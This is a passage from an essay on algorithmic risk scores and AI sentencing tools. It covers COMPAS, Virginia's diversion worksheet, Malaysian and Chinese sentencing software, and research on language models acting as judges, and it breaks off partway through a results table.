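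Those participants were not judges and were not passing sentence, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about Wisconsin's courts. Judges might make better use of the warning if they have read a dozen papers on COMPAS, or they might stop reading it after seeing it in 500 files. A more basic problem is that the warning gives judges reasons to doubt a score without indicating which way to adjust it. If Loomis's score is 8, nothing in the warning's five points suggests whether it should be 6 or 9. The point about minority offenders is even harder to act on, because a judge who lowered only black defendants' scores would be sentencing by race.

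The warnings are still useful because they show defence lawyers what to challenge and discourage prosecutors from presenting the score as settled science. But they cannot provide the information Loomis asked for.

Later courts have not gone much further. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal, although *Assessing Risk*, an article in *Judicature*, predicts more litigation over the due-process problem. In *State v. Headley* (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court held that risk assessments "provide pertinent information that a sentencing judge may consider", according to the 2023 appendix to Stevenson and Doleac's study.

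Two rulings were more favourable to offenders. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a court had denied a man due process by refusing to let him see the full risk assessment used to set his probation terms. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the prison service had broken its statutory duty to keep accurate information, because it kept using risk tools on Indigenous prisoners despite long-standing doubts about whether the tools worked for them. The Canadian approach is promising because it makes the agency check its tool, which a single prisoner lacks the data and money to do.

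### Race and two definitions of a fair score

Less than two months before the Loomis ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than black defendants to have had a low score. The court cited the analysis in support of its warning about minority offenders (ProPublica, *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, 2016).

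Northpointe disputed the analysis. It argued that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone, and that black and white defendants whom COMPAS rated as high risk reoffended at similar rates. ProPublica had measured how often people who did not reoffend had been rated high risk, so both findings could be correct about the same defendants.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 50% of group A and 20% of group B reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people a tool flags as high risk reoffend, and the tool misses 40% of those who reoffend.

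| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffend but missed (false negatives) | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Do not reoffend but flagged (false positives) | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags as high-risk. It is 200 out of 500 (40%) in group A and 80 out of 800 (10%) in group B. A person who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B, even though the label is equally reliable in both groups.

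The general rule takes one line. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *v*) / *v*

For group A this gives 1 × 0.6 × 0.667, or 40%, and for group B it gives 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.667, or 10%. If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can match only if *p* is also the same. The exceptions are a tool that never flags anyone wrongly and one that catches no reoffenders. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in a 2017 paper about the COMPAS dispute.

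The result proves that no imperfect tool can be equal on all three measures when the groups reoffend at different rates. Neither better programming nor replacing the software with a judge can remove the conflict, because the formula applies to any person or program that sorts people into high and low risk.

The formula does not prove that COMPAS was fair. If reoffending is measured by new arrests, and police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct, the tool could predict arrests equally well in both groups and still overstate how much crime group A commits. The formula also does not show whether a developer could have reduced every type of error with better information.

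A court that wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. It could raise group B's false positive rate to 40% by flagging 320 people there who would not reoffend, instead of 80, while still catching the same 120 reoffenders. Only 27% of those flagged in group B would then reoffend, compared with 60% in group A, so a judge would have to interpret "high risk" differently for each group. If the court instead cut group A's false positive rate to 10% and 60% of those flagged still reoffended, the tool would miss 85% of group A's reoffenders.

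The formula quantifies the tradeoffs, but choosing between the options depends on whether it is worse to imprison harmless people from one group more often, to give the same label different meanings for different groups, or to leave more victims unprotected. Victims often come from the same communities as offenders, so missing reoffenders in group A could also harm group A. It also matters how the score is used. If "high risk" leads to an extra year in prison, the 200 false positives in group A are a grave injustice, but if it leads to an offer of drug treatment, many of those people may lose little. Somebody answerable to the public should make the choice between these options openly. Northpointe's customers made this choice, perhaps without realizing it, when they bought the product.

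### Virginia's box for alternative punishment

Virginia has used a risk score to send fewer people to prison. In 1994 it abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. It also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison to free up cells. A state sentencing commission built the tool from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders, and courts across the state adopted it in July 2002.

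The tool was a points worksheet used to predict whether someone would be convicted of a new felony within three years. It covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who had no record of violence and for whom the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommended custody. The points were based on the offence, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier periods in adult custody added only nine. If Leah's shoplifting had counted as a felony in Virginia, she would have scored 13 points less at 31 than at 29 with the same record.

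A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheet. If the total fell below a cut-off, they ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front page, just below the guideline sentence. The judge could impose probation or a short jail term instead of prison, or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason.

Stevenson and Doleac used two comparisons to measure the box's effect. They first compared people who scored just above the cut-off with people who scored just below it. The two groups had similar records, ages and guideline sentences, so any sudden difference in punishment should come from the tick. Those just above the cut-off were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

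They then compared sentences before and after July 2002, using offenders the tool did not cover to account for other changes over time. The tool had no measurable effect on how many eligible people went into custody or for how long. Judges diverted only 44% of the people recommended for diversion. They also seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason to sentence more harshly, although the tool was supposed only to reduce sentences. After its adoption, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

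Reoffending did not fall either. In 2019, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, but the rise was not statistically significant under a stricter test in their appendix. In the 2024 version of the study, they concluded that the tool had not detectably improved public safety or reduced incarceration. This may be partly because the scores were weak predictors, with an AUC of 0.58. A machine-learning model that the researchers built with far more information reached only 0.59.

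Judges also had aims that the score left out, and they spared many young offenders from harsher sentences. The tool counted youth only as a risk factor, because young people reoffend more, but courts have traditionally treated immaturity as a reason for leniency. Relative to older offenders, those under 23 became four percentage points more likely to go into custody after the tool was introduced, and their sentences grew by about 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

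The tool's effect on racial disparities varied from court to court. White offenders were 11 percentage points more likely to score as low risk than black offenders with the same guideline sentence. Earlier incarceration contributed most to the gap, followed by employment, gender and marital status. The commission later removed the social factors. The data show no change in racial disparities across the state, but they are also consistent with a relative increase of about 12% in black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the tool. Black offenders received sentences about 12% longer than white offenders with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge.

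Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. It reports that low-risk offenders served markedly less jail time, but that judges still appeared to discriminate against black offenders. The first result is consistent with Stevenson and Doleac's finding that a tick led to lighter sentences, though they add that these came with heavier sentences for other people.

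Virginia's results only partly support human discretion. The researchers simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool, using four versions because "diversion" could mean probation or a short jail term. Average sentences became shorter in all four, and fewer people went into custody in three. If Virginia had diverted every low-risk offender automatically, it would probably have come closer to its goal of reducing incarceration. Judges' freedom to ignore the tool's recommendation is part of the reason it did not. But the benefit would have gone mainly to older offenders.

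### Whether the last word gives a judge control

A judge made the final decision in each of these cases, so Virginia already had the safeguard it enacted in 2025, when it reserved such decisions for humans. Judges kept a good deal of control. They rejected more than half of the recommendations for diversion, were lenient with young defendants and seem to have used the tool less over time.

The score still influenced judges in ways nobody had intended. One point on a worksheet could separate two people with nearly identical records and put one of them in jail. When the box for recommending diversion was blank, judges knew the state had considered the person for diversion and had not recommended it, even though the blank was not supposed to mean anything. Leaving the box off the form for high-scoring offenders wouldn't help, because a judge who knew the system would notice it was missing.

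A second Virginia tool raised the top of the guideline range for high-scoring sex offenders by up to 300%, and never lowered the range for anyone. Stevenson and Doleac found in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (2019) that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, but sentences for rape fell. They suggest that a judge who is lenient to a rapist risks public outrage if the offender commits another crime, but can defend the decision by pointing to a low score. On that account, judges exercised a form of control by using the tool for their own purposes, but could also shift some of the blame for a bad decision onto it.

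The score can also affect a case before the judge sees it. Prosecutors and defence lawyers in Virginia could use it when negotiating a guilty plea, and close to nine in ten felony convictions came from such pleas. Many plea deals fixed the sentence, so the judge could only approve the deal or send the case to another judge. If Leah's lawyer had accepted six months in jail because of a blank box, instead of holding out for probation, the judge might have signed the agreement without considering the score.

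Courts could at least find out how much a score changes the sentence in cases that judges do decide. A judge could write down a provisional sentence, with reasons, before opening the risk assessment, and then record any change. If Horne had done this, the Wisconsin Supreme Court would not have had to depend on what he said afterwards. This would take a few minutes per case and let an appeal court see whether the score had changed the sentence from probation to prison.

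## Software that recommends sentences in Malaysia and China

The risk scores in Wisconsin and Virginia estimated how likely an offender was to reoffend, and the judge had to turn that estimate into a punishment. Since 2020, courts in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, have used software that recommends the punishment itself, such as ten months in prison. Chinese courts and prosecutors have similar tools. A human still passes the sentence in both countries, but the software advises on the decision that most supporters of AI in criminal cases want to leave to judges.

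### How the Malaysian software reaches a number

Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the state government, developed the system with the judiciary and built it into the courts' electronic case files, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026). At first it covered only drug possession and rape. Abang Iskandar, the chief judge of Sabah and Sarawak, told Liew in *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* that the courts chose these offences because they had the most data on them. Rape is one of the most serious crimes in the penal code, so the Malaysian pilot included far graver cases than England's automatic convictions, which started with offences too minor for prison.

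The system bases its recommendations on sentences in the courts' database from 2014 to 2019 (Chee 2020, *Sabah Court Passed Four Sentences With AI Assistance*). The magistrate types in facts about the offender and receives a recommendation within minutes. SAYS's *A Malaysian Court Just Used Artificial Intelligence To Sentence 2 Drug Offenders* lists the facts used in the first cases as occupation, marital status, age, previous convictions and the weight of the drug. Abang Iskandar's list adds gender and nationality, and includes past acquittals instead of previous convictions. That may be a mistake, since an acquittal is no reason to punish someone more. Neither list includes how a rape was committed, although both may be incomplete.

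The developers removed race from the calculation to reduce bias. They kept nationality, occupation and marital status, which can partly stand in for it.

The calculation itself is not public. Khong and Ho (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, used what the first judgment disclosed to work out what the system might contain, and they discuss two standard methods. One is linear regression, which finds the weighted sum that best fits past sentences. The other is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome, such as prison rather than a fine. With invented numbers, a linear formula for drug possession might be:

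months in prison = 5 + (20 × grams) + (1.5 × previous convictions) + (1 if unemployed)

If Leah had 0.1 grams of heroin, her four convictions and no job, the recommendation would be 5 + 2 + 6 + 1, or 14 months. If she had a job, it would be 13. The formula would add the extra month because unemployed people had received longer sentences in the past, not because anyone had decided that unemployment deserves it.

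### The first cases and the appeals

On 19 February 2020, a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, Jessica Ombou Kakayun, used the system to sentence two men who had pleaded guilty to possessing methamphetamine. Denis Modili had 0.01 grams. The software recommended 10 months and she imposed 12, to send "a clear message" to would-be offenders. Christopher Divingson Mainol had 0.16 grams, according to Gempak, and she gave him the nine months the software recommended.

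The software recommended a shorter sentence for Mainol than for Modili, although Mainol had 16 times as much of the drug. Modili was already serving a sentence for another drug offence, which may explain the difference. Without the formula, neither man's lawyer could check how much his record had added to the recommended sentence.

Before the sentence, Modili's lawyer, Hamid Ismail, objected to the software, telling the magistrate that the court should "confine its mind to materials available in the court", according to the New Straits Times' *Malaysian judiciary makes history, uses AI in sentencing* (2020). Ismail could have answered a precedent cited by the prosecutor, but not a recommendation drawn from years of cases that neither side had put before the court. The defence also relied on two articles of the constitution, SoyaCincau (2020) reports. Article 5(1) allows a person to be deprived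 of liberty only "in accordance with law", and Article 8(1) guarantees equality before the law. Ismail argued that the court had no legal authority to use AI because the criminal procedure code has no provision on it.

The High Court later reduced Modili's sentence but gave no explanation, which left his lawyer's objections unanswered. In a 2025 appeal, Sukerdi bin Damit argued that his ten-month sentence for 0.07 grams, the term the software had recommended, was excessive. The High Court in Sandakan upheld it because the magistrate had applied the right sentencing principles and considered everything relevant. On that approach, an offender challenging a recommendation has to show that the resulting sentence is wrong, the same argument he could make if no software had been involved.

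The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think-tank, found that judges adopted the software's recommendation in a third of the cases it analysed, according to BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia*. Some judges gave lower sentences because of mitigating facts, and others gave higher ones because they thought the recommended sentence would not deter people. The institute also noted that the developers had used only five years of data, from 2014 to 2019, which it considered somewhat limited by international standards.

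The one-third departure rate suggests that judges do not copy the software blindly, but it probably understates the software's influence. Modili's 12 months counts as a departure, yet the magistrate may have started from the recommended ten and added two. Testing this would require comparing similar cases in which the magistrate had seen no recommendation, as in the Dane County bail trial. Ismail worries most about inexperienced magistrates. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he told the Thomson Reuters Foundation, and he expects many lawyers not to appeal.

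### From Borneo to the rest of Malaysia

In July 2021 the Federal Court's registrar announced that magistrates and lower-court judges in peninsular Malaysia would use the system too, as a "quick guide and reference" (Mohanakrishnan (2021)). Courts in Kuala Lumpur began by using it for 20 types of crime. The Bar Council, which represents lawyers, complained that it had received no guidelines and had no chance to comment.

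The peninsular system takes its sentencing patterns from Sabah and Sarawak, on Borneo. A Kuala Lumpur magistrate who follows it brings her sentences closer to those in the two states. This makes sentencing more consistent nationally but could make her sentences less like those of nearby courts. In one Kuala Lumpur assault case in 2021, the software recommended a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the magistrate imposed 1,800.

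The software could also affect decisions before sentencing. Ting's *Pilot use of AI in Sabah, Sarawak court sentencing* reports that Malaysia's chief justice, Tengku Maimun Tuan Mat, said an accused person could use the predicted sentence when deciding whether to plead guilty. This would help defendants who have no lawyer to tell them what to expect. But a tool meant for sentencing would then influence convictions, and a prediction that is too low could lead an innocent person to plead guilty. On the peninsula, however, the registrar said the guidelines were for judges' internal use, so defendants there may never see the prediction.

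By July 2026 the system was in use across Malaysia, and the government still called it a non-binding guideline. The country had no specific rules on AI in criminal cases and no compulsory training for the magistrates who used the system. The government expected to introduce a general AI bill later that year, but the published plans contained nothing about criminal procedure.

Abang Iskandar says that the software has saved time, because reading the past cases that lawyers submit can take an hour or more. That is plausible, but he gives no figures, and neither he nor the Oxford institute reports measuring whether similar offenders now receive more similar sentences. The courts could check this from their own records by comparing the spread of sentences for similar cases before and after February 2020. However, a magistrate who reads only the recommended number, and not the past judgments,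 does not learn the reasons for earlier sentences, such as why a court was lenient.

### Chinese recommendations and the supervision of judges

China has several tools of this kind. A platform called Xiao Baogong recommends sentences to prosecutors, and the 206 System analyses the facts of a case, checks the evidence against standard requirements and proposes a sentencing range to the court, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Some courts have also used software that compares a draft judgment with similar cases and warns when the sentence is unusually high or low. A warning comes after the judge has formed a view, so it is less likely than a recommendation to replace her own reasoning. But it puts pressure on her to explain any unusual sentence, even one that the facts justify.

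In December 2022, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued its *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which apply to courts nationwide and encourage them to use AI throughout their work, including for drafting documents. The state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reports that under the opinions, AI may assist but has no power to decide, and judges remain personally accountable for their judgments. The court repeated this limit in March 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). The opinions are judicial policy, and China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings.

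The same opinion allows courts to use AI results as a supplementary reference in "judicial supervision and management", according to the state newspaper China Daily. This could make a recommendation less optional in practice, because a judge who knows that her superiors may check how far her sentences depart from the software's has a reason to stay close to it, even if no rule requires her to. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) argues more generally that Chinese and common-law courts use the same terms for AI principles, such as transparency and fairness, but mean different things by them. The phrase "the judge decides" may also mean different things in the two systems.

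The limit on courts also does little to restrict the advice that prosecutors receive from software. When a Chinese defendant admits guilt and accepts punishment, the prosecutor recommends a sentence, and by law courts should generally adopt it. If the prosecutor takes that recommendation from Xiao Baogong, the sentence the software proposes can become the final sentence without the judge using AI.

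Chinese officials claim large efficiency gains. Xu and colleagues reported in a journal that AI had cut judges' average workload by more than a third and saved citizens 1.7 billion working hours between 2019 and 2021 (South China Morning Post). These figures cover the entire "smart court" programme, which includes online filing and case management. They do not come from an independent source, and they do not measure whether the sentencing tools recommend suitable sentences.

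### Consistency and inherited errors

The argument for these tools starts from the injustice that a sentence can depend on which judge is sitting. One person may get six months and another 12 for the same offence in similar circumstances. Judges see their own cases and a few appeals, whereas software can show them what sentences the whole court system usually gives. Lord Pannick, an English barrister, has wondered whether a computer program could make sentences more consistent and save money on appeals.

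However, software trained on past sentences also learns judges' mistakes. If courts gave unemployed people an extra month, the invented formula would recommend an extra month for every unemployed offender. Without the software, some would have escaped it by coming before a fairer judge. The mistake can also reinforce itself, because sentences that follow the software become data for its next version. Norms also change. The Malaysian lawyer Charles Hector Fernandez points out that sentences vary with public opinion, and a system based on cases from 2014 to 2019 would keep recommending the sentences of those years unless somebody updated it.

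Supporters can answer that bias is easier to find and remove in a formula than in a judge. A developer can delete the extra month for unemployment in an afternoon. This argument is good when the formula is public, but in Malaysia the defence cannot see it. The argument is also harder to apply to complex models. *Beyond black boxes and biases*, a study of AI as a remedy for inconsistent sentencing, identifies as a central difficulty that such systems weigh all the elements of a sentence at once, which makes their weighing hard to assess or challenge.

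Written sentencing guidelines, which England already has, avoid much of the problem. A public body decides what sentence an offence should normally receive and publishes its reasons. It starts from past practice but can reject it. Software could apply those guidelines and catch arithmetical mistakes without being trained on past sentences. It would miss some of the detail a trained model can capture, but a defendant could challenge its reasoning.

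### Blame, responsibility and mercy

Some opponents would reject even a perfectly consistent sentencing program, because they think punishment has to come from a person. One reason is that punishment expresses blame. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment differs from a penalty such as a parking ticket because it conveys the community's condemnation. On this view, a prison sentence expresses other people's judgment that what Leah did was wrong. A program cannot disapprove of her, even if it prints words of condemnation. A supporter of automation could reply that Parliament expressed the disapproval when it made theft a crime. But Parliament condemned theft in general, and somebody still has to judge how blameworthy Leah's theft was.

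Feinberg's distinction suggests that software could impose many small fines, since they carry little condemnation. That would not include the Kuala Lumpur fine, which was for assault. The distinction also doesn't settle Owen's case, in which a modest fine for travelling without a ticket came with a criminal conviction, which does condemn. More oddly, the argument gives no reason to keep software from deciding bail. The accused is presumed innocent, so refusing bail should express no blame, even though it can put someone in jail for months.

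Responsibility is a better reason to keep humans in charge of detention. The political scientist Chakravarti argues that jurors must feel the weight of possibly hurting an innocent person, and that their verdict shows they are willing to be held accountable for punishment. She is writing about findings of guilt, but judges who send people to prison or refuse bail face the same risk. If Modili had asked who decided on ten months, the developers could have pointed to past judges, none of whom had considered his case, and a magistrate who simply accepted the number could have pointed to the software. A fixed fine is different because the minister who sets it can be asked to defend it in Parliament, and the same defence applies to everyone who pays it.

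The third reason is mercy. Ismail says that judges consider mitigating factors and use discretion, which AI cannot do. Software can take account of mitigating factors if its developers include them, but they must choose the list before they know the case. A judge can respond to something nobody thought to list, such as Leah's sister offering her a room far from her dealer. Discretion can also make a sentence harsher. In Modili's case, the magistrate added two months to the recommended sentence to deter other people, not because of anything about Modili.

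Strictly speaking, mercy has no place in a bail decision, because there is not yet any deserved punishment to reduce. Individual attention matters just as much there as in sentencing, since a threat or a relative's offer of help may not be in any database. It matters for a small fine only when the defendant has something to explain. The legal theorist Lon Fuller thought adjudication depended on letting people present evidence and reasoned arguments to someone who must respond to them. His argument applies as fully to detention as to sentencing. By his reasoning, the Utah bail procedure was also wrong, because human judges decided from a file without hearing the defendant.

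### Whether actual courts are the right comparison

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao argues that software should be compared with courts as they are, rather than with an ideal judge who has unlimited time and no prejudices, as he thinks critics often do. A magistrate with a long list of drug cases may give Modili a few minutes. If software would treat such defendants more evenly, it may be worth using even though it cannot feel the weight of the decision.

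*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter from Leiden University in the same book, accepts that incremental improvements on existing courts can be worthwhile, but argues that nobody can recognise an improvement without knowing the ideal it should approach. It therefore compares human and AI judges by how far each can make legitimate decisions. Legitimacy here covers both whether people ought to accept a decision and whether they do.

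The Malaysian cases support the chapter's objection. The software recommended 10 months for Modili, the magistrate chose 12, and the High Court reduced his sentence without explanation. No later event could show which sentence was right, because the choice depended on what he deserved and what would deter others. Chiao's comparison works better for release before trial, where researchers can count missed hearings and arrests, though they must still decide how to weigh the two kinds of error. It works best for fixed fines, which have a correct answer that anyone can check.

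### Whether people see AI judges as fair

Experiments can study one part of the Leiden test, whether people accept a decision. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans to read about a fictional man, John Smith, who lost a case. He was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. They described both decision-makers as highly competent.

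Participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The gap was about 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, but the differences between these three gaps could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that the public would welcome software for intermediate decisions and object only at sentencing.

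In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, people rated a human 0.58 higher than an algorithm for fairness. A hearing raised the rating by 0.29 and an understandable decision by 0.30, for both humans and algorithms. Together these roughly equal the gap, so people would see an algorithm that hears the defendant and decides understandably as about as fair as a human who does neither. That is a low standard, but the Utah judges and the English magistrates who convict people on the papers come close to doing neither.

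The gap seemed to come mainly from doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness, not from a sense that it could not understand John. If so, better evidence that the algorithm is accurate might close the gap. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, and reading about a stranger's bail hearing is very different from waiting in a cell for one's own.

Later experiments tested the arrangement that Malaysia and China use. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked participants to evaluate decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Across two experiments with 7,651 people, human review removed the fairness gap. Demir, Rose and colleagues likewise found in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) that people rated joint decisions much like human ones.

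Review removed the gap even when the human barely looked at the recommendation, except among Black liberals, for whom it closed only part of the gap. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which a token check makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. Most participants would have thought a magistrate who glanced at the software's ten-month recommendation and signed was as fair as one who had studied the case, so public confidence is poor evidence that a human is really deciding.

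## Language models that draft reasons for a sentence or decide test cases

The Malaysian software recommends a sentence, and the magistrate explains it. A language model can instead write the explanation for a sentence that judges have chosen. In 2025, the Rotterdam District Court tried using AI to help write the *strafmotivering*, the part of a Dutch criminal judgment that gives the court's reasons for the punishment.

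Using a language model to draft the reasons for a sentence is decision support very close to the final sentence itself. The defendant learns from the reasons why she is going to prison, and an appeal court reads them to check whether the judges considered the right things.

### What the Rotterdam court did

The Dutch legal news site Advocatie reports that AI structured and phrased the reasons, and that the judges and a court lawyer then checked its suggestions and changed them where necessary. Nobody entered sensitive information about the case. The judges stressed that AI neither took nor prepared any decision. This implies that they had settled the sentence before asking for text, although Advocatie does not give the order of events. It mentions transparency as a safeguard but does not say whether anybody told the defendant that AI was used.

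The privacy rule limits what the trial can show. If Leah had been the defendant, good reasons would have covered her four convictions, her heroin use and the three months she stayed off it. A model that never received such details could supply only a structure and some standard phrases. That may be why the judges praised the efficiency and clear structure. They gave no figures for the time saved, and a single judgment is weak evidence.

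The judges also concluded that public AI tools were of limited use, partly because of data protection, and suggested a closed internal system that could handle confidential information. The judiciary has since introduced an internal tool, but not for this purpose. In its January 2025 AI strategy, *Verantwoord en innovatief* (De Rechtspraak, 2025), the judiciary expects AI to play a large role in summarising complex files and drafting judgments, but for now it keeps AI out of such high-risk work. It rules out a robot judge altogether. The manager of the AI programme said that staff often asked about using ChatGPT for draft judgments and that he saw no responsible way to allow it soon. In July 2025 a notice to staff confirmed that they could not use AI to draft judgments or summarise case files.

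The Dutch courts' internal tool, RechtspraakGPT, became available on 10 December 2025 to staff who had completed a 15-minute course. They may use it to summarise policy papers or simplify a text, but not to process case documents or help a judge reach a decision. It runs in the cloud, where the courts are not allowed to store case files.

Eight days later the Council for the Judiciary (Raad voor de rechtspraak), which oversees the Dutch courts below the Supreme Court, answered a freedom of information request about AI. Its *Woo-besluit 2025-037* (2025) reported that judges were deciding cases without AI and that the only other AI system in operation removed names from judgments before publication. The council also bars judges and clerks from using commercial tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Hogeschool Leiden's *GAI als onderzoekstool binnen de Rechtspraak(?)* (2026).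 RechtspraakGPT uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. A year after the Rotterdam trial, Dutch judges had no approved tool for repeating it.

### Learned Hand in California

Two of California's largest courts are testing Learned Hand, a tool that can write a draft before the judge has decided. It combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to produce research memos and draft orders, according to the news organisation CalMatters. Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement with the tool's developer, and the court's attorneys mainly use the tool for memos in civil and probate cases. Los Angeles County began its pilot in February 2026 under a contract worth about $314,000.

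The Los Angeles contract also includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal division, on motions to suppress evidence and motions from convicted people who want their cases reopened. Suppose police searched Leah unlawfully and found heroin. If the judge excluded the heroin, the drug charge would probably fail, so this intermediate decision would determine whether there was ever a sentence. Nathan Hochman, the county's chief prosecutor, worries that a bad ruling could wrongly imprison someone or let a guilty person go free.

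The public knows little about how the court will judge whether the tool is ready for criminal cases. Officials would not describe their criteria in detail to CalMatters. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy but had not published any results. Both courts refused to say whether the parties know the tool is being tested on their cases. Their policies require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document, so a judge who rewrote one paragraph of an AI draft would apparently not have to disclose that AI wrote the rest.

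The Los Angeles court says it tests the tool on motions judges have already decided, and that it is months, if not years, from putting such a tool into use. The contract also allows tests on live cases. Old motions are a sensible place to start, because the court can compare each draft with the actual ruling without risk to anybody. But these tests cannot show how a draft influences a judge, because the judges ruled on those motions without one. To find that out, the court would have to provide drafts in a random half of new cases, as the researchers in Dane County did with risk scores.

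Some judges worry about that influence. California's Racial Justice Act lets people challenge a conviction or sentence that they believe resulted from racial bias. One Los Angeles judge told CalMatters that two colleagues had described how the tool could write tentative decisions on such petitions. The judge feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The court and the company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, deny any plan to use the tool this way, although the court confirms that the contract would permit it.

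Klapper defends the tool by arguing that courts cannot hire enough people to keep up with their workload. He says people can test his software for bias, which he considers an advantage over human judges, though he doesn't claim it is free of bias. He has a point, since nobody can give a judge the same petition 500 times, changing only the name each time. His argument would be more persuasive if the company published its tests.

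### Whether models follow the law

A court that relies on a model's drafts needs the model to follow legal rules, give the same answer to the same question, ignore irrelevant wording and invent nothing. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

*Judge AI* (2025), by the law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The model decided a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges were more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, and precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. GPT-4o followed precedent and largely ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried changing its instructions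 to make it behave more like the judges, but this did not work.

A later study, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, on a civil case about which state's law applied to a car accident. The model chose the legally correct answer every time, whereas 61 federal judges had done so about half the time.

These results are impressive, but they support some uses much more than others. A model that applies rules so strictly could be very good at checking whether a sentence exceeds the legal maximum. It is less clear what following the law would mean for Leah, because it allows anything from a discharge to prison for her theft. Ignoring sympathy is also not always a virtue in sentencing, because a defendant's circumstances are often legally relevant.

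*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules by Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports five experiments in which at least some models considered both a rule's wording and its purpose, much as people do. For example, if a sign bans vehicles from a park, most people hesitate to say that an ambulance driver has broken the rule.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from spring 2025, on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears public procurement disputes. The models did reasonably well on the knowledge test, but none passed the written judgment. One examiner said a judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Factual correctness averaged 72%, and legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time.

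Those scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026, and procurement law is very different from sentencing. The examiner's remark may stay relevant for longer, because as drafts improve, a judge will find fewer mistakes in them and may read the next one less carefully.

### Consistency and persuasion

Suttle and Lillis tested how far a model's decision depends on who argues the case in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (2026). This is probably the research that The Irish Times covered in *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026), which reported that AI "judges" can be "very persuadable".

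The researchers took 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Then 20 model set-ups acted as judges. Some were the same model with different settings, and some of the advocate models also served as judges. Each judge received the facts and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates assigned to sides at random. If a judge model decided purely on the merits, every advocate should have won about half the time.

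Their measure of persuadability for a pair of advocates is:

persuadability = |wins by A − wins by B| / (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials out of 100 and B wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means it made no difference who argued the case, and 0.5 means the same advocate always won.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The differences were much larger when the strongest advocate, usually GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, usually GPT-4o. The table converts those scores into win rates for five of the judge models. It also shows how often the result changed when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides, and how often a model repeated its most common answer when given only the facts.

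| Judge model | Released | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Result changed with the order | Repeated its usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
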